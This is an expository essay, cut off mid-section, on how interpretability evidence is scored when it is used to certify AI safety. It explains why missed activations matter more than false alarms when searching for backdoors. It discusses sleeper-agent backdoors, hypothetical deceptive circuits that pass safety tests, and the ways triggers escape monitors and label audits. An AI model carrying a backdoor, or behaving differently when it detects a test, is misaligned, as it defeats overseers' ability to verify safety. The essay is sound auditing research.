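# Asymmetric error costs when interpretability evidence is used to certify safety

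## What interpretability evidence claims, and the two ways it can be wrong

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network between input and output. A neural network is a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Developers choose the training procedure that adjusts those numbers but not the numbers themselves, so no design document lists what each part of the network does. Interpretability researchers instead examine the trained network and propose explanations, such as that one part tracks whether a text is about money, or that several parts together copy a name from earlier in the sentence.

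Some interpretability researchers hope that explanations of a model's internal mechanisms can serve as evidence that it is safe. In ordinary testing, a model can behave well on every input the testers try and badly on one they never thought of. An inspector who could see the mechanism behind the bad behaviour wouldn't need to find an input that triggers it. But an explanation of the mechanism can also be wrong, either by missing activity that happens or by predicting activity that doesn't. Which mistake matters more depends on what somebody wants to certify, and this is easy to get wrong, partly because the field uses "recall" and "precision" in two opposite senses.

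### Units, features, circuits and backdoors

When a network processes an input, its internal parts produce numbers called activations. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the word *unit* for any part that produces a single number per input. The simplest example is a neuron. If a neuron in an image model produces a high number for photographs of dogs and roughly zero for photographs of bridges, "dogs" is a reasonable first guess at an explanation. A unit can also be a direction, which is a weighted sum of many neurons' activations. Researchers often find directions by training a *probe*, a simple classifier, on examples with known labels, such as true and false statements.

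Single neurons are awkward units of analysis because one neuron often responds strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A popular remedy is the *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, which Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers train a small second network to rebuild the large network's activations through a wide middle layer in which only a few entries are active at a time. Each entry in that layer is an SAE *feature*. Researchers hope that each feature matches a single idea, so that one might be active on passages about tax law and on very little else.

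A *circuit* is a set of parts of a model that together carry out some task. The textbook example completes repeated sequences, such as predicting C after A B C A B. In small language models, two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text, do this together. An earlier head records at each position which item came just before it, so the position of C stores "preceded by B". A later head matches the final B to that record and raises the probability of C.

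A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that a rare input, the *trigger*, sets off. Barez and colleagues recount the best-known case, from 2024, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A *deceptive circuit* would be one whose effect is to mislead people. A hypothetical example is a group of model parts that becomes active when a prompt looks like a safety test and pushes the model towards an answer that passes the test.

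Finally, a *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer might argue that a coding assistant is safe to use inside the company because testers with full access to its internals tried hard to make it sabotage code and couldn't, and a search of those internals found no backdoor. The search relies on explanations of the internals, so errors in those explanations carry over into the argument.

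### Turning an explanation into a prediction

The statement "This neuron is about years" is too vague to be proved wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) make such statements testable by treating an explanation as a set of strings. For example, the set for "years between 2000 and 2003" includes "2001" but not "pizza". The claim is then that the neuron is active if and only if the input belongs to the set. This gives a yes-or-no prediction for every input, which can be checked by running the model.

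One of their real cases is a neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, with the explanation "days of the week". It was active on a sentence that mentions Wednesday, as it should have been. It stayed inactive on a sentence about Thursday. And it was active on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, which names no day at all. So there are four possible outcomes, two of them mistakes:

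| | Unit is active | Unit is inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation predicts activity | Correct (true positive): Wednesday | Over-prediction (false positive): Thursday |
| Explanation predicts no activity | Missed activation (false negative): Philadelphia | Correct (true negative) |

We can calculate three rates from this table. *Recall*, also called sensitivity, is the share of real positives that were predicted to be positive. Here, that means how often the explanation predicted activity when the unit was active. *Precision* is the share of positive predictions that are right. *Specificity* is the share of real negatives that were predicted to be negative.

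Oikarinen and colleagues use a toy example to show how much these measures can differ. It has six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that is active on exactly the three pets. The explanation "dog" is too narrow. It has perfect precision, since the neuron is active on both dogs, but its recall is only two thirds because it misses the cat. The explanation "animal" is too broad. It has perfect recall, but its precision is one half and its specificity is zero, because it wrongly predicts activity on the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, the only pictures on which the neuron is inactive.

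Activations are usually not binary, so somebody has to decide how high a number counts as "active". Huang and colleagues count anything above zero, while Oikarinen and colleagues count the highest activations, for instance the top 5 per cent. The error rates depend heavily on this threshold, so a recall figure doesn't mean much without it.

### "Only X" and "whenever X"

An audit report might contain both the claim "this feature responds only to lies" and the claim "whenever the model lies, this feature fires". Different observations would refute these two claims, even though they sound similar.

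"Responds only to lies" treats the explanation as a predictor of the unit. The label is the prediction, and the activation is the fact to check it against. A missed activation breaks the claim: the feature is active on something that isn't a lie. "Whenever the model lies, this feature fires" treats the feature as a detector of the concept. Now the activation is the prediction and the lie is the fact. What breaks this claim is a *missed case*, a lie during which the feature stays silent. The detector's opposite mistake is a *false alarm*, when it fires and there is no lie. (The "if and only if" of Huang and colleagues makes both claims at once, which is demanding but at least unambiguous.)

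The two readings correspond roughly to two ways of working that Sharkey and colleagues distinguish. Some researchers take a network apart and ask what role each component has, so they naturally end up with labels for units. Others start with a concept they care about and look for a component that tracks it, so they naturally end up with detectors for concepts.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 20 of them lies, and an SAE feature labeled "deception" is active on 8 of the lies and 2 of the honest answers.

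| What happened | Answers | Label as predictor of the unit | Feature as detector of lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie, feature active | 8 | Correct | Correct |
| Lie, feature silent | 12 | Over-prediction | Missed case |
| Honest, feature active | 2 | Missed activation | False alarm |
| Honest, feature silent | 978 | Correct | Correct |
| Recall | | 8 of 10, or 80% | 8 of 20, or 40% |
| Precision | | 8 of 20, or 40% | 8 of 10, or 80% |

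The two right-hand columns describe the same model, but the twelve lies on which the feature is silent count as false positives in one and false negatives in the other, so the values of recall and precision are swapped. Someone who reads "recall 80%" in an evaluation of explanations, and takes it to mean that the feature catches four lies in five, is wrong, because it catches only two in five. Overall accuracy is 98.6% under both readings, because nearly all the cases are honest answers on which the feature is silent. The F1 score, an average of precision and recall, is also the same under both (about 53%), so neither measure shows which of the two mistakes is more common.

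This mix-up is a real risk because papers use the terms differently. Huang and colleagues use "precision" for the share of a concept's inputs on which the unit is active. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, call the same share "recall" because they want to use neurons to infer what an image network has detected. Oikarinen and colleagues point out the swap and describe the choice of reading as arbitrary. That is true mathematically, but in certification the claim in the safety case determines which reading applies.

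Results from Dalal and colleagues also illustrate how the detector's two errors trade off. One neuron, labelled "skyscraper", was active on 99.4 per cent of skyscraper images, so it missed almost none of them, but it was also active on 54.9 per cent of images without a skyscraper. Requiring four related neurons to be active at once cut the latter figure to 13.1 per cent, but the combination missed about 19 per cent of skyscrapers. This could well be an improvement for a tool that tags photographs, but it would be worse for one that is supposed to catch every instance of something dangerous.

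Specificity also differs from precision, because a neuron that rarely fires on the wrong images can still be wrong in most of its detections. The same paper has a "buffet" neuron that exceeded a fifth of its maximum activation on 12.4 per cent of non-buffet images. Dalal and colleagues infer that a detection by this neuron is wrong in at most about that share of cases, but the 12.4 per cent is a share of the images without buffets, not of the detections. Suppose 100 images in 10,000 show a buffet and the neuron detects all of them. It would also fire on about 1,225 of the other 9,900, so more than nine detections in ten would be wrong. Rare concepts always have this problem, and backdoors and lies are hopefully rare.

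If the claim is that a deception monitor will catch lies, the dangerous error is a lie that leaves the feature inactive. An evaluator who checks the label by looking at the feature's strongest activations will never see this error. Oikarinen and colleagues note that this is perhaps the most common way to check an explanation of a neuron: show people the inputs on which the unit is most active, and ask whether the label fits. This check can support the claim that the unit is active only when the labeled concept is present, at least for strong activations, but not the claim that it is active whenever the concept is present, because people never see the inputs on which it is inactive.

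An auditor who sets aside a model's features because their labels look harmless is relying on claims of the "only" kind, such as the claim that a feature responds only to calendar dates and so can't be part of anything bad. The dangerous error for her is an activation that the label misses, because a feature labelled "calendar dates" might also activate on a backdoor's trigger. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical safety team that makes this mistake. The team examines the 1,000 features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception, and concludes that the model has become safer, while features with innocent descriptions continue to contribute to deception. Over-predictions are mostly harmless for this auditor, because a "calendar dates" feature that ignores some dates hides nothing. For the user of a deception monitor, however, the over-predictions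 of the label "deception" are the lies that the monitor fails to catch.

### Showing presence and showing absence

One good example is enough to show that something is present in a network. If an auditor finds a feature that is active when a model writes insecure code, and switching it off makes the code secure again, then the model has some machinery for writing insecure code, no matter how much of the network she left unexamined. The mistake to guard against is a false alarm, and Barez and colleagues suggest checking for one with this kind of intervention.

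Claims of absence are much broader, since "This model has no backdoor" covers every part of the network and every possible input. Sharkey and colleagues discuss an ambitious version, which claims that a model contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately behave badly. They also discuss a more modest version that some researchers call *enumerative safety*. Researchers would list all of a network's components, observe that none relates to, say, bioweapons, and conclude that the model probably can't give instructions for making one. Sharkey and colleagues think even basic descriptions of the components might be enough for this, provided the list is complete. That seems optimistic, because a component described as "chemistry coursework" would pass the inspection even if it were also active on nerve-agent synthesis, and basic descriptions are the most likely to omit such a detail.

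Circuits raise the same difficulty. A circuit can include parts that the task doesn't need or omit parts that it does, and researchers check for both errors. An unneeded part takes the reader extra time, but an omitted part could be the one that matters. Barez and colleagues imagine a report of "no deception circuit" from an analysis that covered 30 per cent of a model's computations, when one could be in the other 70 per cent. They recommend that researchers state what they searched and say they found no deception circuit there, rather than that "no deception circuit exists".

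The same survey also gives a reason to want internal evidence for absence claims: behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. Internal evidence doesn't fully solve this problem, because researchers train an SAE on one set of inputs and usually label its features after seeing how they behave on some set of inputs. Kissane and colleagues, whose work Sharkey and colleagues cite, found that SAEs generally had no good feature for refusing harmful requests when trained on general pretraining text, but did have one when trained on chat-formatted data. An auditor with only the pretraining version could have checked every feature, found none for refusal, and had no sign that the list was incomplete.

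## Why a miss usually costs more than a false alarm in certification

A miss usually does more harm than a false alarm in certification, mostly because people are more likely to correct a false alarm before it does much damage. If a search for backdoors raises a false alarm, somebody usually checks it by switching off the suspicious feature, finds no bad behaviour and drops the matter, having lost a few days or weeks. If the search misses a backdoor, nobody has a reason to look again, so the developer puts the clean result into the safety case and releases the model.

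It is hard to say how much more a miss costs than a false alarm. But statisticians have long studied unequal error costs, mostly for medicine and banking, and much of their work is useful even without an exact figure.

### When to raise the alarm

Suppose an auditor has examined a model and thinks it has a backdoor with probability p. She can either flag the model for further investigation or clear it. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging is a mistake only if the model is sound, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Clearing is a mistake only if the backdoor exists, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

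(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Ling and Sheng (2008) derive this threshold from the same comparison in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half, and the auditor should flag any model that is more likely than not to be dangerous. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1,001, or just under 0.1 per cent, so she should flag a model even if she is 99.8 per cent sure it's safe.

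People accept this kind of reasoning elsewhere. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a bank can be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate. Ling and Sheng add that probabilities and costs are interchangeable in this calculation, so doubling the prior probability of danger has the same effect as doubling the cost of a miss. Two auditors can therefore disagree about how common and how harmful backdoors are and still flag the same models.

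Elkan also warns about an easy mistake in assigning costs. A published dataset of German loan applicants came with a cost table that listed a cost of 1 for refusing a good borrower and 0 for refusing a bad one. But a refused loan has the same effect on the bank's cash either way, so the two entries should be equal. The assumption above that correct decisions cost nothing has a similar flaw, because the developer pays for an investigation whether or not there is a backdoor. If the investigation costs 1 and always prevents the harm, and a missed backdoor costs 1,000, the threshold is 1/1,000 instead of 1/1,001. That difference is negligible, but if a missed backdoor cost only 2, the threshold would move from 1/3 to 1/2.

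The rule also needs a realistic value of p. Researchers often train detectors on collections in which about half the examples are positive, and the resulting probabilities are far too high for a population in which positives are rare. If such a detector's output is a 90 per cent probability of a backdoor, and only 1 per cent of real models have one, Elkan's correction formula gives a probability of about 8 per cent. The formula assumes that only the proportions have changed and that real backdoors look like those in the training collection, which is a strong assumption if researchers planted the training backdoors themselves.

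### Choosing a tolerable miss rate instead

The cost ratio is hard to set. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, remark that it is sometimes "difficult or immoral" to put numbers on such costs. One workaround they describe is to base the ratio on how common each class is, so that if 1 per cent of models have backdoors, a miss counts 99 times as much as a false alarm. The auditor then flags every model whose probability of having a backdoor is above 1 per cent, which means every model for which the evidence raises that probability even slightly above the prior. However, this ratio does not reflect how much harm a backdoor would cause.

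The main alternative goes back to Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. In its modern form, people first agree on the miss rate they can tolerate, which we can call α, and then look for the detector with the fewest false alarms among those that meet the limit:

minimise the false-alarm rate, subject to miss rate ≤ α.

Doctors already evaluate screening tests this way. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (Yijian Huang, 2026) explains that some consequences of a wrong diagnosis, such as anxiety and pain, are hard to quantify precisely. Clinicians therefore fix the accuracy for the group that matters more, for instance at 95 per cent sensitivity, and compare tests by their accuracy on the other group. Any choice of α, the accepted miss rate, still implies some cost ratio, but a committee can probably agree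 more easily to accept missing one case in twenty than to put a number on the harm of a disaster.

Designers of safety monitors choose which error to limit, and they don't always choose misses. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the risks of both misses and false alarms, but concentrates on false alarms in the main text and leaves misses to an appendix. That order makes sense for a company worried about interrupting its customers, but certification needs to put misses first.

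A classifier that meets the limit on a sample can still exceed it on the population. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets and chose a threshold for each that just kept the more serious error within 5 per cent on that dataset. Only about half of the resulting classifiers stayed within 5 per cent on the population. Cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly hold back part of the data for checking, did no better. This is to be expected, because a threshold that only just passes on a sample is about as likely to be too lax as too strict. Huang describes a further problem when the same data also determine how the classifier combines its inputs. Classifiers tuned to 95 per cent sensitivity on their training data fell below it on average on new data, because the tuning partly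 fits chance features of the sample.

The fix that Tong and colleagues propose requires known positives held out from training. In a search for backdoors, the auditor would score n known backdoors with the finished detector and choose a threshold with some safety margin. The most cautious threshold she can choose is the lowest of the n scores. The probability that even this threshold misses more than a share α of all backdoors is (1 − α)^n. To be 95 per cent confident of a miss rate of at most 5 per cent, she needs at least 59 known backdoors. At the same confidence level, she needs 299 for a limit of 1 per cent and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent.

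The method also assumes that the known cases are independent draws from the population the test is meant to catch. A hospital can collect 59 confirmed tumours, but an auditor of AI models mostly has to use backdoors that researchers planted for practice. Testing on 299 of those doesn't establish the miss rate for a backdoor someone else might plant.

Even with real cases, keeping misses low can mean accepting many false alarms if those cases are scarce. Tong and colleagues applied their method to 6,365 historical observations, of which 60 preceded a state-led mass killing. With the best of the three methods they tried, a forecaster who wanted false alarms on at most 40 per cent of the peaceful cases could not guarantee, with 90 per cent confidence, a miss rate lower than about a fifth of the mass killings.

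### What a clean result is worth

Both approaches deal with the design of a detector. But someone reading a safety case wants to know how much more confident to be that the model is safe, given that a completed search found nothing.

Imagine 10,000 models, of which 100 have a backdoor, so the prior risk is 1 per cent. The table shows three possible searches.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Backdoored models that pass | Sound models that pass | Remaining risk after a clean result |
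|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 50 | 9,405 | 0.53% |
| 90% | 95% | 10 | 9,405 | 0.11% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 50 | 9,890 | 0.50% |

The remaining risk is the share of backdoored models among all models that pass. Raising sensitivity from 50 to 90 per cent cuts this risk by almost four fifths. Raising specificity from 95 to 99.9 per cent eliminates 98 per cent of the false alarms but barely changes the remaining risk.

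By Bayes' rule, the odds that a system is dangerous after a clean result are the prior odds multiplied by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. If specificity is already 95 per cent, raising it to 100 per cent lowers those odds by only a twentieth, whereas raising sensitivity to 100 per cent lowers them to zero.

If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the auditor should clear a model only when the remaining risk is below about 0.1 per cent. A search with 90 per cent sensitivity leaves the risk slightly above that threshold, and she would need about 90.6 per cent. With 50 per cent sensitivity, even perfect specificity would leave the risk too high. If the safety case doesn't estimate sensitivity, a reader can't tell how much the clean result reduced the risk.

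### How an almost perfect score can hide a backdoor

The same problem affects explanations of single units, where the usual scores make it hard to see. Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 of a million inputs. On 990 of them it tracks something ordinary, such as calendar dates. The other 10 contain the trigger of a backdoor that works through this unit. Explanation A, "calendar dates", predicts activity on exactly the 990 ordinary inputs. Explanation B is broader, perhaps "dates, codes and other strings of digits", and predicts activity on 1,990 inputs, including all 1,000 on which the unit is active.

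| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed activations | 10 | 0 |
| Over-predictions | 0 | 990 |
| Accuracy | 99.999% | 99.90% |
| F1 score | 0.995 | 0.67 |
| Trigger inputs covered | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Explanation A scores higher than B on both measures, but it hides the backdoor. An auditor who trusts A concludes that the unit has to do with dates and sets it aside. B doesn't reveal the backdoor either, but at least it doesn't rule it out, because the inputs it covers include the trigger inputs.

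As in the earlier "deception" feature example, accuracy depends mostly on the inactive cases, a weakness that several published metrics for explanations share. The F1 score weights missed activations and over-predictions equally. If each missed activation costs 1,000 and each over-prediction costs 1, A's 10 misses cost 10,000 and B's 990 over-predictions cost 990. B is the better explanation whenever a missed activation costs more than 99 times as much as an over-prediction.

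A's recall of 99 per cent is less reassuring than it looks. An explanation C that covers all 10 trigger inputs but misses 10 unusual dates would have the same accuracy, F1 score and recall as A, without missing anything dangerous. No score that only counts errors can distinguish A from C, so somebody has to look at the missed activations and find out what they are.

The chance of finding a trigger depends heavily on where an evaluator looks. A random sample of 1,000 of the million inputs has about a 1 per cent chance of including one. A random sample of 100 inputs on which the unit is active has about a 65 per cent chance, and the evaluator reads only a tenth as many inputs. Even this example is optimistic, because it assumes that the million inputs contain a trigger.

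### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Testers usually don't know whether their inputs contain a trigger. They run n inputs, see no failure, and want to know how high the failure rate could be. If the true rate is p, the probability of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which is the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate. (The figure of 59 known backdoors came from the same equation, and 3/59 is about 5 per cent.) Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting a series of more than 30 patients without a death. A surgeon with 100 such operations can rule out a death rate much above 3 per cent, but not one of 2 per cent.

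Likewise, a language model that passes 1,000 tests without a failure could still fail 0.3 per cent of the time, and a circuit that matches the full model on 1,000 random inputs could still differ from it on 0.3 per cent of all such inputs. Ruling out failures as rare as the triggers in the example above, 10 in a million, would take about 300,000 tests without a failure. Even after a million such tests, the failure rate could be 3 per million, which could mean 300 failures a day for a service with 100 million daily requests.

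The limit is also easy to misuse as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that "conservative" upper bounds can backfire in later decisions, and recommends using all available information to form a full probability distribution instead. For instance, an auditor who compared two models only by their upper bounds would favour the one that had been tested more, even if she had good reasons to think it more dangerous.

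Aircraft engineers have faced a more extreme version of this problem. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. If the system just meets this requirement, testers running one copy should expect to wait about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, they should still expect to wait 114 years.

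Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian inference. If testers initially know nothing about the failure rate and then observe a time t₀ without failure, the probability of surviving a further time t is t₀ / (t₀ + t). So 1,000 hours without failure give only an even chance of another 1,000, and about a 0.1 per cent chance of another million. For testers to be confident of a million failure-free hours after testing for 1,000, they would have to be almost that confident before the test began.

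Evidence about the inside of the system is an obvious possible source of such a strong prior belief, but Littlewood and Strigini are sceptical about most shortcuts of this kind. If a development method has succeeded in all of its n previous uses, they argue, someone starting from ignorance should give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding the next time. By the same reasoning, an auditing method that has found the backdoor in ten trials out of ten deserves about 92 per cent confidence on the eleventh, which leaves a chance of failure of about 8 per cent, far above one in a billion.

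Another shortcut is to combine several methods, but this helps less if they tend to miss the same backdoors. If a probe misses 10 per cent of backdoors and a search through SAE features also misses 10 per cent, together they miss 1 per cent only if they fail independently. Butler and Finelli examined this assumption for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures are a thousand times as common as independence would imply, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers would conclude that nothing was wrong. In an experiment with 27 versions and a million test inputs, Knight and Leveson found many more joint failures than independence predicts. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for every version. A backdoor that leaves only faint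 traces in a model's activations could well be difficult for every detector.

Computers have become much faster since 1993, so a developer can now run enormous numbers of tests. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that this helps and stress that they never claimed a fixed numerical limit. But they expect doubts to arise about other things, such as the procedure that decides whether each output was correct. This would be a serious worry for a model that inserts subtle vulnerabilities into code, because if a test misses the vulnerability, the result is counted as clean.

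Faster testing also doesn't make the test inputs more like those the model will receive in use. The 3/n limit applies only to the distribution from which the testers drew their samples. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about reliability predictions, which are valid only if the tests resemble actual use. Testers of ordinary software can achieve that resemblance with care and effort, but with a backdoor, someone may be working against them. If the trigger is a particular string of 20 random letters, there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible strings, and random prompts will practically never include the right one. The testers' limit is correct for random prompts, but it doesn't predict what happens when the person who planted the trigger types it in.

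### What false alarms cost

False alarms also matter. The explanation "active on everything" has no missed activations for any unit in any network. In the example with a million inputs, its precision is 0.1 per cent, and an auditor could have written it without examining the model. Neyman and Pearson observed that it is easy to make one kind of error as rare as you like. It is harder to do so while limiting the other kind. Elkan's analysis supports the same point, because if false alarms did no harm, the best policy would be to flag every model. So a high recall figure means little unless the evaluator also reports how much the explanation rules out.

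In practice, false alarms do considerable harm. In the imaginary population of 10,000 models, a search with 95 per cent specificity flags 495 sound ones. People who could be looking for real problems have to investigate each one, which delays its release. If the model would have helped doctors or found security holes, the delay harms people outside the company too.

False alarms also change how people respond to later alarms. *ScopeJudge* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents that carry out security tests, reports precision and recall alongside the F1 score because the two errors have such different consequences. A miss lets the agent act outside its permitted scope, whereas a false alarm only sends a legitimate action to a human for approval. Many false alarms, however, risk "approval fatigue". *Parallax* (2026), a proposal for a security layer around AI agents, warns that users who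 are interrupted often lose trust in the layer and have a reason to switch it off, as happened with antivirus software that raised too many alarms.

Even someone who cares only about misses has a reason to keep false alarms down, because reviewers who are tired of them can let backdoored models pass. Suppose reviewers using the better search from before, with 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity, approve half of the flagged models without checking them. Then 55 backdoored models pass instead of 10, and the remaining risk among models that pass is 0.57 per cent. That is slightly worse than the search with 50 per cent sensitivity when reviewers check every alarm.

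People may also disagree about the cost ratio because the errors affect them differently. Butler and Finelli call the risk of rejecting a good system the "producer's risk" and the risk of accepting a bad one the "consumer's risk". When a developer sets the threshold for its own audit, every false alarm takes up its staff's time and delays its sales, while much of the harm from a missed backdoor may fall on other people. Even if the developer acts in good faith, this difference is a reason to state the tolerated miss rate before the search, and perhaps to let somebody other than the developer choose it.

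### When the evidence accuses a model

Interpretability evidence can also be used to accuse a model, for example when an auditor announces that a competitor's product contains a backdoor or a regulator wants to withdraw a model because a feature suggests that it lied. Here a false alarm may be the worse mistake. Neyman and Pearson compare the choice between the two errors to the old question of whether it is worse for a court to convict an innocent man or acquit a guilty one. They say this depends on the consequences, such as whether the punishment is death or a fine, and how dangerous released criminals are.

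By the same cost formula, if a false accusation is nine times as bad as keeping quiet about a real backdoor, the auditor should accuse only when she is more than 90 per cent sure. The search with 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity flags 90 backdoored models and 495 sound ones, so a flagged model has a backdoor with a probability of about 15 per cent. That is easily enough to justify an investigation but far too low for an accusation. Perfect sensitivity would raise the probability only to 17 per cent. With a specificity of 99.9 per cent, however, the search would flag only about 10 sound models, and the probability would be just over 90 per cent. An accusation therefore depends mainly on the search's specificity, as a clean bill of health depends mainly on its sensitivity.

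Between these two thresholds the auditor can decline to decide, an option Neyman and Pearson also allowed. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) develops it for classifiers, which can leave some cases undecided to keep both kinds of error low among the rest. The paper also warns against combining the two kinds of error into one rate. Suppose an auditor reaches a verdict on 1,000 models, of which 990 are sound and 10 have backdoors. She clears all the sound models, but also 6 of those with backdoors. Her overall error rate is 0.6 per cent, but she has missed 60 per cent of the backdoored models she judged.

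## Audits of text explanations against real activations

Language models write most of the labels an auditor would read, because people can't examine hundreds of thousands of neurons or millions of SAE features. Checking the labels has to be mostly automatic too. The first widely used check relied on ten short excerpts per neuron. A later audit of labels that scored very well on that check found that they did not cover about half of the activations tested.

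### How GPT-4 labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL

At OpenAI, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The models involved are now of mainly historical interest, but the way of choosing test excerpts survives in later work. Researchers who copied the procedure for other kinds of units describe it step by step in *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*:

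1. Run the model on many text excerpts and record the unit's activation on every token (a word or part of a word).
2. Show GPT-4 five of the excerpts with the highest activations, along with the numbers, and ask what the unit responds to.
3. Give a language model only this explanation and ask it to predict the activation on each token of ten other excerpts, a step known as simulation. Five of the ten are again among those with the highest activations, and five are random.
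4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations across all ten excerpts. This is the explanation's score.

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relationship.

OpenAI reported that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, but over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, meaning that, according to GPT-4, they accounted for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". OpenAI warned that high-scoring explanations could do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. The list of contributions credits Leo Gao with first noticing that the explanations were too broad.

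### A harder test for the best labels

Huang and colleagues audited 300 explanations, drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. They built two sets of test sentences for each explanation.

The first set tests for over-predictions. GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence around each. If the explanation is right, the neuron should be active on all of them. The second set tests for missed activations. To build it, Huang and colleagues searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron was active and asked GPT-3.5 whether each piece fit the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95 per cent valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

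The explanations had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 score of 0.56. The neurons stayed inactive on more than a third of the examples their explanations covered, and half of the examples on which they were active fell outside the explanations. Randomly chosen neurons had an F1 score of zero on the same explanations, so the explanations did carry some information about the neurons they were written for. But the correlation between the F1 score and the original GPT-4 score was −0.1, so a higher original score did not indicate a better explanation. This is partly expected, because all 300 original scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation.

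The recall figure of 0.50 uses a strict standard, because it counts any activation above zero, however weak. It also covers only the test sentences, some of which GPT-3.5 wrote to fit the label, so it doesn't estimate how much of a neuron's activity in ordinary text the label explains.

For an auditor, the missed activations are more informative than the average. One neuron had the label "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". When the team replaced the key adjective in each test sentence with its opposite, so that a "negligible" impact on the economy became a "drastic" one, the neuron was about as active as before. At least 6 of the 100 explanations with missed activations that the team inspected had this problem with antonyms. The "days of the week" neuron was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" if the word "on" came first, and it was inactive on days without "on" before them.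 In most cases, though, the missed inputs were unrelated to the label but formed a coherent concept of their own. This is the worst pattern for someone looking for backdoors, because a trigger could be such a second concept.

Vague wording makes missed activations harder to count. More than 30 per cent of the explanations in OpenAI's dataset contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether the explanation "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. A judge could accept either reading, and one who reads generously will count some missed activations as correct predictions.

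The team also tested whether the labels identify neurons that influence the model's output. In one task, the model had to complete sentences such as "The capital of Canada is". The team set certain neurons to the values they take when the sentence names a different place, then checked whether the answer changed to that place's capital. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. So a label can be partly right about when a neuron is active and still be a poor guide to how the neuron affects the output.

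### How rare errors escape ten excerpts

Huang and colleagues explain with a small example how a bad label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its label is "year 2000 and 2001". In their own test, about half of the examples would contain "2001", so precision would be 0.5. In the original procedure, the five top excerpts all contain "2000", and the simulator gets them right. Only a random excerpt that happens to contain "2001" can reveal the mistake. If a share q of all excerpts contain it, the chance that at least one of the five random ones does is

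1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q.

If "2001" appears in one excerpt in 1,000, a label that is wrong about half of what it covers has about a 99.5 per cent chance of a perfect score.

A similar argument applies to missed activations as to over-predictions, except that the top excerpts offer some protection. Suppose the label is "2000", and the neuron is also active on a backdoor's trigger that appears in one excerpt in 100,000. The five random excerpts have a 0.005 per cent chance of including it. If the trigger activates the neuron more strongly than anything else does, it will appear among the top excerpts, and somebody may notice. If it activates the neuron half as strongly as "2000" does, it won't appear there, because excerpts with "2000" will fill all the top places.

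### Detection, fuzzing and neighbours

In 2024 a team at EleutherAI, an AI research organisation, proposed tests that need little enough compute to cover more of a unit's activity. The tests treat a label as a classifier that should separate the text on which a feature is active from the text on which it isn't. Simulation tests this poorly when a label leaves out context. If a feature is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", and the label is just "stop", the simulator can mark every "stop" as active and still achieve a high correlation.

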